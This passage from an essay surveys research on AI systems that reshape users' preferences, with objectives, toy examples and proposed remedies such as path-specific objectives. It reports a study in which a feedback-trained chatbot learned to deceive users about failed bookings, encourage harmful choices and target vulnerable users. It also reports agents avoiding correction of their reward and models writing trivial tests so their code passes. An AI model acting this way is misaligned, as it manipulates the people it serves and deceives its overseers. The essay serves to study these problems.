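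Real chatbots have also moved people in the direction opposite to Bob's. In *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*, people who believed conspiracy theories talked to a chatbot that got them to reflect on the uncertainties in their theories, and afterwards they believed the theories less strongly. The researchers had designed the chatbot to cause this change of belief. Many people would approve, but a committed believer might have scored the plan beforehand much as ordinary Bob scores his own conversion.

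### Seven objectives

If a person can change, an objective has to specify which of her states of mind is used to score each step. In the table, θ₀ is her state at the start, θₜ her state at step *t*, and θₕ her state at the end. Σ means the sum over all steps.

| Objective | What the AI maximises | Why someone might choose it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ *r*(*t*, θₜ) | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | It rewards moving people into states that give higher scores |
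| Final | Σ *r*(*t*, θₕ) | People often judge better in retrospect | Earlier objections count for nothing, so influence can pay even over one step |
| Initial | Σ *r*(*t*, θ₀) | If later changes of mind earn nothing, there seems to be no reason to cause them | It can cause lock-in, push people away from θ₀ and leave them miserable |
| Natural-shift | Σ *r*(*t*, θ), averaged over the states θ she might be in at step *t* if the AI did nothing | She can develop, but the AI gets no credit for changing her | It can't value improvements on her natural course, and influence can still pay |
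| Constrained | Σ *r*(*t*, θₜ), using only policies that keep her on the baseline | It forbids influence outright | Often the only policy left is to do nothing |
| Myopic | *r*(*t*, θₜ), one step at a time | An AI that ignores the future can't plan to profit from changing her | Some influence pays at once, and the AI is less capable |
| Privileged | Σ *r*(*t*, θ*), for one chosen state θ* | One point of view may be the right one | Somebody has to choose it, and the AI may still push her away from it |

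The first three objectives count the preferences a person has at each moment, at the end, and before the change, respectively. Carroll and colleagues also propose an eighth, which allows influence only if she would prefer the result to inaction in every state she could reach.

The final objective gives the least protection against an AI changing what people want. Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman called Alice who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for junk food. An assistant that aims at her eventual satisfaction, and gives no weight to her original request, learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging her about vegetables. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it.

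Designers rarely choose one of these objectives by name, but Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods come close to several of them. A recommender system that learns to maximise clicks over a long session is close to the real-time objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Chatbot developers often have people compare finished answers, then train the model to produce the kind people prefer. If each word counts as a step, this resembles the final objective, because the reader judges the answer after all of it has affected her. It looks more like the myopic objective if a step is a whole reply. A system that first learns what someone wants and then optimises for it over a long period is close to the initial objective. The privileged objective resembles an older proposal to serve what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

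These matches depend on generous assumptions, such as that the system can identify the state of mind behind each piece of feedback. Without them, the system learns a mixture of judgments that many people made at different times. Training on this mixture amounts to using the privileged objective with a point of view that nobody chose and that perhaps nobody has ever held.

### Lock-in

Scoring everything by a person's initial preferences protects Bob's attachment to control if he starts out as an ordinary user, but it can fail if he already believes conspiracy theories when the AI first measures his preferences. The highest-scoring policy is then to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he stopped believing them, the AI would convert him again, against his wishes at the time, because his initial preferences would have favored it.

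Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. The term comes from discussions of whole societies fixing their values permanently, but they apply it to one person using one system. In their example, Charlie starts using a therapy chatbot while he endorses some unhealthy habits of thought. The developers learn his preferences and train the chatbot to score well on them over long simulated conversations. The chatbot may then encourage those habits long after he would otherwise have begun to question them. Measuring his preferences again every few months may not help, because the chatbot will have kept them much the same.

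This objective therefore protects the woman only if someone measures her preferences early enough. If they are measured after she has got used to having the AI decide, the AI scores 8 a month for overriding her, for the rest of her life. If she began to want control back, the AI would have a reason to talk her out of it.

A more mechanical example is a cooking game in which a person and a robot make soup together. Each soup needs three onions and one plate. They score 25 points for every soup they deliver, and the person also gets a little extra from doing whichever job she likes. Each onion or plate she handles moves her halfway towards caring only about that item.

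Suppose she starts out caring only about plates. A robot with the initial objective has a reason to stop her from ever putting an onion in a pot, even when it would help with the soup, because she might come to like it and spend less time on plates. A robot with the real-time objective has a reason to get her to love onions, because each soup takes three onions but only one plate, which gives her more to enjoy. It could block the plates until she gives in and starts on the onions. Like the AI with the forty screens, it wouldn't need to say anything to her.

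*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) suggests another route to lock-in. An assistant that remembers past conversations keeps refining its model of the user, and it may acquire a hidden incentive to make her more predictable by reinforcing the views she already has. As the assistant seems to fit her values better, she is likely to trust it more, which gives it more influence over those values. This argument is based on incentives, not an experiment, but if it is right, lock-in could also affect people whose assistants keep learning about them.

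### Pushed away from one's own values

Optimizing the initial objective can also change the preferences it uses for scoring. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will find that he hates it.

The best policy by Derek's initial preferences is to make him a poet and keep him one. He then rates his life at −10 per step, but the objective doesn't count the preferences he has as a poet, so the best policy would be the same if he rated it at −10,000. The AI gains nothing from his loss of ambition, which is just a consequence of the life that his initial, ambitious preferences rate highest.

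An attachment to control could disappear in the same way. Suppose the woman values self-reliance so much that, by her present standards, her best life is one in which she decides everything herself. An AI that scores her life by those standards might hand her every pension form and insurance renewal, with a long list of options for each. After five years of this, she might never want to make another decision. The AI would have destroyed her attachment to control by indulging it, and the outcome would still score well under the AI's objective.

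Ignoring changes in people's preferences removes the AI's reward for causing them, but doesn't stop it from causing them while pursuing something else. The natural-shift objective has the same weakness. If nobody interferes, Derek stays ambitious, so that objective also scores his years as a poet by the preferences he had when he dreamed of becoming one.

### Long horizons and short ones

Converting Bob wasn't optimal over one or two steps, and Carroll and colleagues prove a general result about when a longer horizon makes such a change optimal under the real-time objective. Their theorem covers cases with two states of mind, where chance plays no part, a particular action moves the person from the first state to the second, and she can't go back. The result depends on two long-run averages of the AI's score per step. One is the best it can achieve after the change, as judged by the changed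 person, and the other is the best it can achieve without the change, as judged by the unchanged person. If the first is higher, every optimal policy changes her when the horizon is long enough.

The proof works because the cost of changing her is fixed while the gain accumulates. If the later average is higher by some amount ε, the advantage grows roughly as ε*H* and eventually exceeds any fixed cost. Say the woman's attachment is worth 1,500 units instead of 15, but still falls to 2, this time for good. The first month now scores −1,490 and each later one still scores 8, so overriding her pays from month 188, a little under sixteen years in. Caring a hundred times as much delays the point at which it pays but doesn't remove it. (Bob's case is outside the theorem because he recovers when the AI stops, although his sum comes out the same way.)

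In the theorem, distant rewards count in full. If the AI counted each month at 99 per cent of the one before, all the later months together would be worth at most 8 × 99 = 792, and she would be safe. But the same discount would reduce a benefit thirty years away to less than 3 per cent of its value, so the AI would be bad at planning a retirement.

Keeping the AI short-sighted rules out influence that takes many steps or raises its score only later, but the AI can still change what people want without planning to. If each decision gains 10 units, an AI that looks one month ahead will respect the woman's choice, since overriding her scores −5. If each gains 20, it will override her straight away, which will wear down her attachment even though the AI never considered that effect.

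A clickbait headline gets a click now but reduces the reader's trust in the site later. A system that optimizes only for the next step will therefore choose clickbait, while one that optimizes over a longer horizon may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. However, a system with a longer horizon might also learn how to make people addicted, which a system with a one-step horizon could not learn.

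The horizons that reward influence are not always those above a single threshold. In one of the paper's constructed cases, influencing a person scores −10 on each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each step, while leaving her alone scores 1 a step. Influence has the higher total only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. An engineer who tested the system only at 5 and 20 steps would wrongly conclude that it had no incentive to influence anyone.

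It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively optimizes. Suppose a video site always recommends whichever video its model predicts will lead to the most viewing over the rest of the session. Each recommendation is a greedy choice, but the prediction includes later viewing, and the site keeps retraining the model on the results of its own recommendations. Carroll and colleagues point out that this loop is a standard way to solve the long-horizon problem, so with accurate predictions it would reach the same policy as a system that planned the whole session.

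The next table shows what an optimal AI does in three of their examples over a horizon of several steps. It leaves out the privileged objective, where the optimal behavior depends on whose point of view the designers pick.

| Objective | Bob, starting as his ordinary self | Derek, starting with his ambition | A reader who still trusts the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Shows news until the last step, then clickbait |
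| Final | Converts him | Makes him a poet, then lets him stop just before the end | Shows news |
| Initial | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Shows clickbait |
| Natural-shift | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Shows clickbait |
| Constrained | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Shows news |
| Myopic | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Shows clickbait |

Only the constrained objective avoids all the bad results, and it does so by choosing inaction every time (showing news counts as inaction here). That would make it a poor objective for a tutor or a therapist, whose job is partly to change people. It also stops the AI from overriding the woman even when a decision gains 20 units and both sets of her preferences favour overriding her, because getting used to being overridden would move her preferences away from the baseline.

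### Language models trained on user feedback

These examples are toy cases with made-up numbers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, looked for similar behaviour in a chatbot that they trained to get a thumbs-up from its users. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training. In each round it talked to simulated users, played by other language models, and the researchers trained it on the users' approval or disapproval. They used four kinds of conversation:

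- Users tempted by drugs, violence or theft talked to the chatbot as they might to a therapist. It learned to encourage them, because that was what they approved of.
- Users asked it to book a trip, and the booking tool failed. It learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway.
- Users wondered whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. It learned to leave out the drawbacks, because users who went ahead had a good time and rated its later replies more highly.
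- Users asked political questions. It learned to agree strongly with whatever opinion the question implied, however extreme.

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, although nobody had told the model to manipulate anyone. The original model had shown almost none of it outside the third setting.

Many real users would rather hear a hard truth from a therapist, so the researchers reran the therapy conversations with mostly sensible users. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded bad advice, the model learned to recognise them from hints in their background notes, such as a remark that someone was gullible or relied heavily on the chatbot. It gave everyone else good advice. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024) gives the example of a user called Pedro, whose meth addiction is recorded in the chatbot's memory. A tester who never posed as someone like Pedro could easily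 conclude that the model was safe.

The remedies the researchers tried didn't work well. Mixing ordinary safety training into each round barely reduced the harmful behaviour, but improved the model's results on safety tests. Having another model filter out bad conversations before training helped somewhat more, but the chatbot sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often rated the manipulative models no worse than the original. When the researchers gave the models a private space to reason in, the reasoning was mostly strained justification for whatever training had rewarded, but some of it looked like deliberate strategy.

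Williams and colleagues accept that their simulated users don't represent real ones in every setting, and they call the setup, in which harmful choices lead to good ratings, unrealistic. But they think it's plausible that a minority of real users are vulnerable, and a minority is enough for a model to learn to manipulate them. The model was small even for 2024, and they expect stronger training methods to make such manipulation more effective.

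### Gaming feedback and changing values

Williams and colleagues call what they found *feedback gaming*, and most of it doesn't change people's preferences. The traveller approves of the chatbot because he thinks he has a ticket, and he will stop approving when he learns at the airport that he doesn't, but he wanted to travel throughout. The man tempted by drugs already wanted the encouragement the chatbot gave him. The conversations about smoking come closest to changing preferences, because there the chatbot changes what an undecided person does, and her experience then affects her later ratings. But these conversations are only two turns long, so we can't tell from them whether any change in values would have lasted.

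The dynamic-reward framework can blur this distinction, because θ includes beliefs and moods as well as values, but the distinction matters for the argument about control. Gaming exploits a gap between the rating a person gives and how well things are going by her own standards. An objective that measured preference satisfaction accurately would not reward the AI for a false booking, so better measurement could, in principle, prevent gaming. It would not prevent reshaping, because even a perfect measurement would show that the woman's attachment to control really had weakened.

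Training on feedback might lead an AI from gaming that feedback to reshaping a person's preferences once it deals with her for months and remembers her. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually moves a user's preferences towards its own objectives and then appears to be serving her wishes. The paper recommends fitting models to individuals, but it acknowledges that a model that has learned someone's values and weak points has also learned which arguments and emotional appeals will work on her. It describes what could happen and reports no case in which training had this result.

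There is some evidence from real people that AI can change what they want from it. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes research at the UK's AI Security Institute that followed people over time as they used AI for companionship. They came to seek more AI companionship but enjoyed it less, and systems that showed moderate interest in a relationship created stronger attachment than those that showed the most. Gausen connects this with training that optimises for people's short-term preferences.

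These people seem to have acquired a want without a matching pleasure, rather like the cravings in Parfit's addictive drug example. The want is for company, so it isn't directly evidence about control. But a developer who rewarded a system for how often people came back would count the change as an improvement, even though people's ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation would be falling.

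## Objectives that give an AI no reason to change preferences

Most of the objectives so far reward an AI for changing people because their changed preferences feed back into its score. Another approach is to remove this feedback. The AI can still affect people's preferences, but its score is calculated as if it hadn't. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) develops a general version of this idea. Under its method, an AI that manages the woman's savings would still be scored on how her retirement turns out, but would gain nothing by making her care less about who decides.

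### Delicate state

The method divides the world into two parts. The robust part contains whatever designers are happy for the AI to steer, such as the balance in an account. The delicate part contains things that are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose.

Farquhar and colleagues list several reasons why a reward might be hard to write. There may be no defensible way to rank the possibilities, as with people's political views, or there may be a ranking that nobody trusts the designers to describe. The law may forbid rewarding a result that is easy to describe, such as a trading system raising a share price. The delicate thing may also be the reward mechanism itself, which can't punish tampering once someone has tampered with it.

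The woman's attachment to control is a good candidate because few people would want engineers to decide how much she should mind being overruled, and an AI that tried to weaken her attachment might succeed.

The method removes the AI's incentive to change her attachment without giving it an incentive to keep her attachment constant. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had already drawn this distinction in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They thought having no incentive to change people's preferences was often better than having an incentive to preserve them, because good arguments and evidence also change people, and a system shouldn't get in the way of that. Because the method allows such changes, it is less restrictive than the constrained objective, which often leaves the AI with nothing to do.

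### Tracing an incentive through a diagram

To find out whether an objective rewards control over something, Farquhar and colleagues draw a *causal influence diagram*. One kind of node stands for the AI's decision, another for the utility it maximises, and the rest for everything else that matters. An arrow means that whatever is at its tail can directly affect whatever is at its head. A much simplified diagram for the savings AI has two routes:

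AI's action → her savings → score

AI's action → her attachment to control → score

An AI has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable *X* when its effect on *X* makes a difference to its score, apart from anything else its action does. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves that a single-decision diagram of this kind allows such an incentive if and only if some path of forward-pointing arrows runs from the decision through *X* to a utility node. The first half of the path, from the decision to *X*, rules out variables that the AI would like to control but can't affect. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticises an earlier definition for including them.

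The lower route passes through the woman's attachment, so the AI may have an incentive to weaken it. Whether it does depends on numbers the diagram doesn't show, such as whether her attachment is worth 15 units or 1,500. If there were no such path, the AI would have no incentive to weaken her attachment, whatever the numbers were. The rule also doesn't cover side effects. Even if every optimal policy changed *X* in the same way, there would be no control incentive on *X* if the change didn't improve the score.

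### Scoring an action against a baseline

A *path-specific objective* gives the AI credit only for effects that don't pass through the delicate state. The idea comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who showed in 2001 how to define one thing's effect on another along chosen causal routes. Medical researchers use these path-specific effects to study how a treatment works.

Let *S* be the robust state, *Z* the delicate state, *a* the action under consideration and *ā* a default action. An ordinary objective scores *a* by

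*R*(*S* under *a*, *Z* under *a*),

whereas a path-specific objective scores it by

*R*(*S* under *a*, *Z* under *ā*).

Preferences also affect the rest of the world. For example, a woman who minds being overruled may close her account. The AI therefore has to calculate *S* as if her preferences had also followed the default course. In effect, it plans for an imaginary woman whose savings respond to its actions but whose attachment to control is unaffected by them.

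Nobody can watch the same woman live both lives, and experiments generally can't measure these effects over more than one step. Designers have to simulate them or make further assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to fill in *Z*:

- A *policy baseline* works out how preferences would develop if some trustworthy default policy were in charge. This is the most principled choice, but it needs a good simulation of the whole system.
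- A *state baseline* uses a rule for how preferences usually develop, for example that people grow slightly fonder of whatever they already like best.
- A *fixed* baseline assumes that preferences stay as they are, which is reasonable if designers can record them and expect little change.

Each of these removes the control incentive, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the AI's own action, even indirectly.

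### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues first tried the method on a small made-up problem. An agent earns reward for reaching an ice cream, which is melting. The long route earns 1 because the ice cream has mostly melted by the time the agent arrives. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing on it beside a river, and the agent can get past only by knocking them into the water.

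A standard agent shoves the person off the short path and collects a reward of 10. For the path-specific agent, the person's position is treated as delicate, and the objective scores every plan as if the person were still on the path. Under that assumption, the short path would still be blocked after a shove, so the agent takes the long path for a reward of 1.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty of 11 for barging would have worked just as well, and explain that they chose an easy case to show the mechanism. Their method is meant for things like political views, where nobody knows how to write the penalty.

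Farquhar and colleagues then made the agent act at random a tenth of the time, so it occasionally knocked the person into the river by accident. When that happened, the agent decided what to do next from the new position. The path was clear, so it took the short way and earned 10. Its average return rose to 1.43. Farquhar and colleagues think this behavior is often what we want, because the agent adapts to a change that it didn't seek.

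### A simulated news feed

The other experiment uses a simulation by Krueger and colleagues, who were studying incentives that stay hidden until the training method changes. A recommender can predict clicks better by learning what its users like, or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. A short-sighted learner normally misses the second possibility. But developers sometimes train many systems in parallel and periodically replace the worst with copies of the best. This favours systems that have made their users predictable, even if none of them was looking ahead.

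Krueger and colleagues checked this with a game in which an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous choice. An agent that cares only about the current round should always defect. With an outer selection process like the copying, however, some agents learned to cooperate, which benefits them only in later rounds.

The news simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article, and a recommender earns 1 for each click. Users who click become more loyal to the site, and by assumption all users become more interested in whatever they see. Farquhar and colleagues treated interests as delicate and loyalty as robust, reasoning that a site may fairly win loyalty by giving good service. They then changed the score used to choose which systems to copy, to give no credit for changes in users' interests.

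Over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three baselines slowed the drift in users' interests, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. The recommenders lost no meaningful accuracy, and training time rose by less than 15 per cent. Loyalty changed about as fast as before, as intended.

But the drift didn't stop. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because users in this simulation come to like what they see. Accurate recommendations caused more, because an accurate system keeps showing people the same topics. Krueger and colleagues had proposed a different remedy, moving each system to a new copy of the user population at every step so that it can't benefit later from changing any one population. In the experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, this slowed the drift at first, but it also made the systems more accurate, which led to more drift in the end.

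Choosing between versions of an AI can have the same effect as the copying. A company might never reward its savings AI for weakening customers' attachment to control, but try several versions for a year and keep the one with the best welfare score. A version whose customers happened to stop minding being overridden would have an advantage. To prevent this, the company would have to use the path-specific score both to train the versions and to choose between them.

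### Earlier versions of the idea

Farquhar and colleagues present several earlier proposals as special cases of their own. The simplest is the *frozen preference model* from Everitt and colleagues. A recommender earns its reward from the clicks that a separate model predicts, not from real clicks, and the model describes the user as he was before the recommender influenced him. Changing his opinions then gains the recommender nothing. But the model has to be free of the recommender's influence, and one way to ensure this is to train it on how people respond to each post when they see it on its own.

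*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses agents that could alter their own reward function. One solution is to have the agent judge all future events by its current reward function. But the user may update that function later, and an agent that takes this into account has a reason to prevent the update. In the paper's example, the user wants diamonds, but the agent is initially rewarded for collecting rocks. An agent that anticipates the correction avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that plans as if its reward function will stay the same doesn't avoid the user, so the function is corrected and the agent ends up collecting diamonds.

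Their other main solution includes *counterfactual reward*, in which the agent follows the reward function its user would have settled on if the agent had behaved according to some safe default. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an envelope. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone will have written in the envelope an hour from now can write the reward itself. If it must instead maximise the reward someone *would have* written if nobody had switched it on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope.

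Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with counterfactual reward may ignore a user's real change of mind if she wouldn't have changed her mind under the default. Suppose the AI finds an error in the woman's pension statement and, once she understands it, she asks the AI to take over. Without the AI she would never have seen the error, so the AI might ignore her request.

#### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

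Armstrong and colleagues study agents that learn what to aim for while they act. In their example, a child asks a parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer as final. Becoming a banker gives a reward of 10, and becoming a doctor gives a reward of 1.

If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", choosing whom to ask amounts to choosing the career. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process *riggable*. A process is *unriggable* if the agent can't change, on average, which reward function it will end up with. It is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so that asking reveals the answer without affecting it. For example, the child's process is uninfluenceable if the parents always agree.

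Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. The chance that it ends up wanting white to win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the switch, because it is much easier to lose at chess on purpose than to win.

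Riggable learning can also give an agent a reason not to ask. In one grid-based test, an agent knows that both parents would say "doctor", but counts each career as half right until it has asked. It avoids both parents and goes for the banker's money, which it values at 4.9. By the doctor's standard, it earns −0.1, while an agent using the counterfactual method goes for the stethoscope and earns 0.9.

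An AI that learned the woman's preferences by asking her could behave in much the same way. It might put off asking whether she still wants to set her own rate, or ask at the end of a long day of paperwork, when she is most likely to say that she doesn't care. If the learning process were uninfluenceable, the AI would gain nothing by choosing when to ask. But Armstrong and colleagues admit that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers would have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking.

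### Work since 2025

These proposals date from 2019 to 2022, and researchers tested them only in small simulations, if at all. Causal influence diagrams are still in use. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) uses them to guide language-model agents in decisions such as whether to run a piece of code. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses them to formalise the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows.

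The closest successor to the path-specific objective is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a training method by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025). Like the myopic objective, it keeps the AI short-sighted, but it tries to make up for the lost foresight by having an overseer judge how useful each step is likely to be. For each step, the AI earns the immediate reward plus this approval, and nothing that happens later changes that total. Farquhar and colleagues use the path rule to prove that a MONA agent has no control incentive over later states or rewards.

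In one MONA experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests that its code passed easily. The MONA version earned less measured reward, but its code did much better on a separate set of good tests. The gain depends on keeping outcomes out of the overseer's approval, because the problem could return when approval of a step reflected what had actually happened after it.

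A savings AI trained this way would gain nothing from spending months weakening the woman's attachment, unless the overseer approved of each step. The AI would still have an incentive to mislead the overseer into approving its actions, and the method doesn't prevent influence that earns a reward in a single step. If the woman were the overseer, the AI could earn a reward with one persuasive conversation. Farquhar and colleagues also accept that the AI won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't understand, and in January 2025 they did not recommend the method for the systems that existed then. Their tests involved code, loan applications and a grid with a camera, so none included a person whose wants could change.

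### The method applied to the woman's savings

Suppose the designers treat the woman's attachment to control as delicate and use a fixed baseline. When the AI makes its plan, being overruled is a loss of 15 units to her, so the objective counts overruling her as a loss of 15 units whatever the AI does to her.

| What the AI does | Ordinary score, *g* = 10 | Path-specific score, *g* = 10 | Path-specific score, *g* = 20 |
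|---|---|---|---|
| Respects her choice | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overrides her as she is | −5 | −5 | 5 |
| Reshapes her, then overrides her | 7 | −6 | 4 |

The AI gains nothing by changing her preferences, just as under the rule that counts only what she wanted before the change. But it still overrides her if the higher saving rate is worth 20.

The designers also have to list the right preferences to protect. If they protect her attachment to control but forget her taste for spending, the AI can talk her into liking thrift and gain 10 units minus the cost of persuading her. But if they protect all her preferences, the AI gets no credit for helping her acquire a taste she would be glad to have.

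#### When attachment fades by itself

Suppose the AI also pays the woman's bills, as she asked, and does this well. She gets out of the habit of thinking about money, and her attachment to control falls by 1 unit a month. The AI isn't aiming for this and gains nothing by speeding it up.

If the baseline is reset at every decision, the score for overriding her is 10 minus her attachment at the time. After six months her attachment is 9, so the score is 1 and the AI overrides her. It does what the barging agent does when the person is already in the river. The result is close to that of the original plan, although the AI never had a reason to bring it about or to warn her that it was happening.

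Designers could instead keep using the attachment she had at the start. Overriding her then scores −5 however much she changes, so the AI leaves her choice alone. But *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* points out that a system aligned to someone's past preferences will fit her less and less well as things change. Such an AI would also plan around her old habits. It might assume that she still reads every statement, and rely on her to catch errors that she stopped looking for years ago.

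A third option, essentially the natural-shift objective, is to forecast at the start how her attachment would develop without the AI and score each decision by that forecast. Suppose her attachment would have stayed at 15 until she was seventy and then fallen to 2.

| Attachment used for scoring | After six months of good service | At seventy |
|---|---|---|
| Her attachment at each decision | 10 − 9 = 1, so the AI overrides her | 10 − 2 = 8, so the AI overrides her |
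| Her attachment at the start | 10 − 15 = −5, so the AI respects her choice | 10 − 15 = −5, so the AI respects her choice, though she hardly minds any more |
| A forecast of her attachment without the AI | 10 − 15 = −5, so the AI respects her choice | 10 − 2 = 8, so the AI overrides her |

The forecast seems to give the best answer in both columns, but it has to cover thirty years of a life that she won't live. Errors will accumulate, and nobody will be able to check the forecast against what would have happened.

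### Who chooses the baseline

Farquhar and colleagues recommend deriving the baseline from a policy that people can trust, and say that choosing what to treat as delicate is a complicated ethical decision. They don't say who should make either choice, but in practice the developer probably would. A company that earns fees from managing people's money has a reason to forecast that its customers would have lost interest in managing it themselves anyway, and that forecast would be hard to disprove.

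Using a world without the AI as the baseline isn't neutral, either. *Constructive Alignment* says that such a baseline helps limit manipulation but isn't enough where people's existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence. If the woman's reluctance to save came from a gambling habit, an AI that got no credit for changing her preferences would have no reason to help her stop wanting to gamble. For education, the paper suggests comparing the AI with a human tutor, who would also change what a student cares about, but it leaves the general choice of baseline open.

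The comparison is further complicated if the woman's bank, insurer and employer each use an AI system, because each system may treat the others' effects on her as part of the natural course of events. If the bank's assistant makes her care less about control, the insurer's can take advantage of the change without having caused it. Each system could then pass a test of its own incentives while she lost control of one decision after another.

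Deciding what goes into the diagram is also hard. The forum post *incentives from a causal perspective* reports that some incentives can be inferred only from a causal model of the agent's surroundings. Engineers can draw such a model fairly confidently for a reward function stored on a computer. To draw one for a person, they would have to separate her attachment to control from her trust in the AI, her tiredness and her opinion of her own arithmetic, all of which affect one another.

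### Whether unplanned influence is harmless

The method makes people safe only if their preferences are what Farquhar and colleagues call *stable*, meaning that an AI that isn't trying to change them is unlikely to harm them. They compare this to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but stays shut if you fumble with it or even use it as a hammer. They point out that the earlier proposals also depended on this assumption implicitly.

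It is much harder to show that something is stable than that it is unstable, which a single bad example can do. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political views may be fairly robust, since people hold them even though many others already try to change them. The wish to run one's own life might be robust too. Rich people have had stewards and accountants for centuries, and many still insist on making the decisions. But stewards cost money and make mistakes, and few people have ever had one who handled everything well.

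Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, worried more specifically that an agent with no incentive to control people's opinions may still influence them systematically if those opinions are correlated with what it is rewarded for. In an example from a comment on *counterfactual control incentives*, a site could get the most clicks by showing panda posts, because the first one would make the user keener on pandas. A recommender with the incentive removed ignores its influence on the user and shows cat posts instead. It does less to change him than would be profitable, but the posts it shows may still change his opinions.

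Farquhar and colleagues give a more troubling example, in which the content that most interests a person, given his existing views, would also radicalise him. A recommender whose only objective was to interest him would therefore radicalise him anyway. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, an influence incentive would remain, because every optimal policy would move him away from his baseline.

The woman's case could be similar. The help she values most might be the kind that spares her from thinking about money at all, and that same help might weaken her attachment to control the fastest. An AI with a path-specific objective would then give this help to every customer like her because it was good help. If a year of such service lastingly reduced what people would pay to stay in charge, their attachment to control would not be stable in the sense the method requires.

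## Allowing helpful preference change without letting the AI choose it

Suppose the woman with the savings also lies awake worrying about money, and asks the AI to help her worry less. If it succeeds, it will have changed her. An AI that gets no credit for changing people has no reason to help her, and one that must keep her on her baseline has a reason to refuse. Yet people go to tutors and therapists, and argue with friends, partly because they expect to end up caring about different things.

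A good rule would let the AI treat her worry but stop it from weakening her attachment to control so that overriding her counts as a smaller loss. The two are hard for an observer to tell apart because both take months of friendly conversation about money, and she may be glad of either afterwards. One proposal is to give every version of her a veto. Others are to set standards for how a change comes about, to ask her which changes she wants, or to reward the AI for what she is able to do. The papers making these proposals include toy calculations and simulations, but no trials with people.

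### A veto for every version of a person

Carroll and colleagues call a policy *unambiguously desirable* if every state of mind the person could reach would rate it at least as highly as inaction. In symbols, for every reachable state θ,

EU(policy, θ) ≥ EU(inaction, θ),

where EU is the expected total score when θ judges every step. Inaction always passes. To get more than that where possible, they add that the AI must pick an efficient policy, meaning that no other policy that passes is better by the standards of one state and at least as good by the standards of all the rest.

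Suppose the woman can reach only two states, her original one and the one the AI's conversations would produce. The table shows each policy's score under her original preferences and then under her reshaped ones.

| What the AI does | If *g* = 10 | If *g* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Respects her choice | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Overrides her as she is | −5 and 8 | 5 and 18 |
| Reshapes her, then overrides her | −6 and 7 | 4 and 17 |

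If the higher saving rate is worth 10, the AI has to leave her alone. If it is worth 20, the AI may override her with or without reshaping her first, but reshaping her is worse by 1 unit on both counts, so the AI overrides her without it. The rule also does not require putting her feelings before and after the change on one scale, since each version of her compares the policy with inaction on her own scale.

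But a veto is easy to trigger. On a bad night, the woman may find any talk of money unbearable, or feel sure that worrying keeps her out of debt. If she can reach a state in which she rates the sessions below inaction, the AI is not allowed to offer them, even though she asked for them. A tired Diana could veto her exercise trainer in the same way.

A more capable AI would also face more vetoes, because it could bring about more states of mind. If it could persuade the woman that comfort is sinful, it would need approval from the ascetic she would become before doing anything for her pension, even if it didn't intend to persuade her. It would never need approval to do nothing, however desperate for help some version of her might be.

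Carroll and colleagues accept that in many settings the rule will permit only inaction, and suggest that developers should then ask whether to build the system at all. *Constructive Alignment* objects that a rule this cautious makes alignment trivial. One could ignore the more outlandish states, but then somebody has to decide which versions of the person count, and the rule was supposed to avoid that decision. Carroll and colleagues' examples also assume that the AI knows every state and how each one arises. A real system would have to learn this, and might miss the one version of the person who would have objected.

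### Standards for how a change comes about

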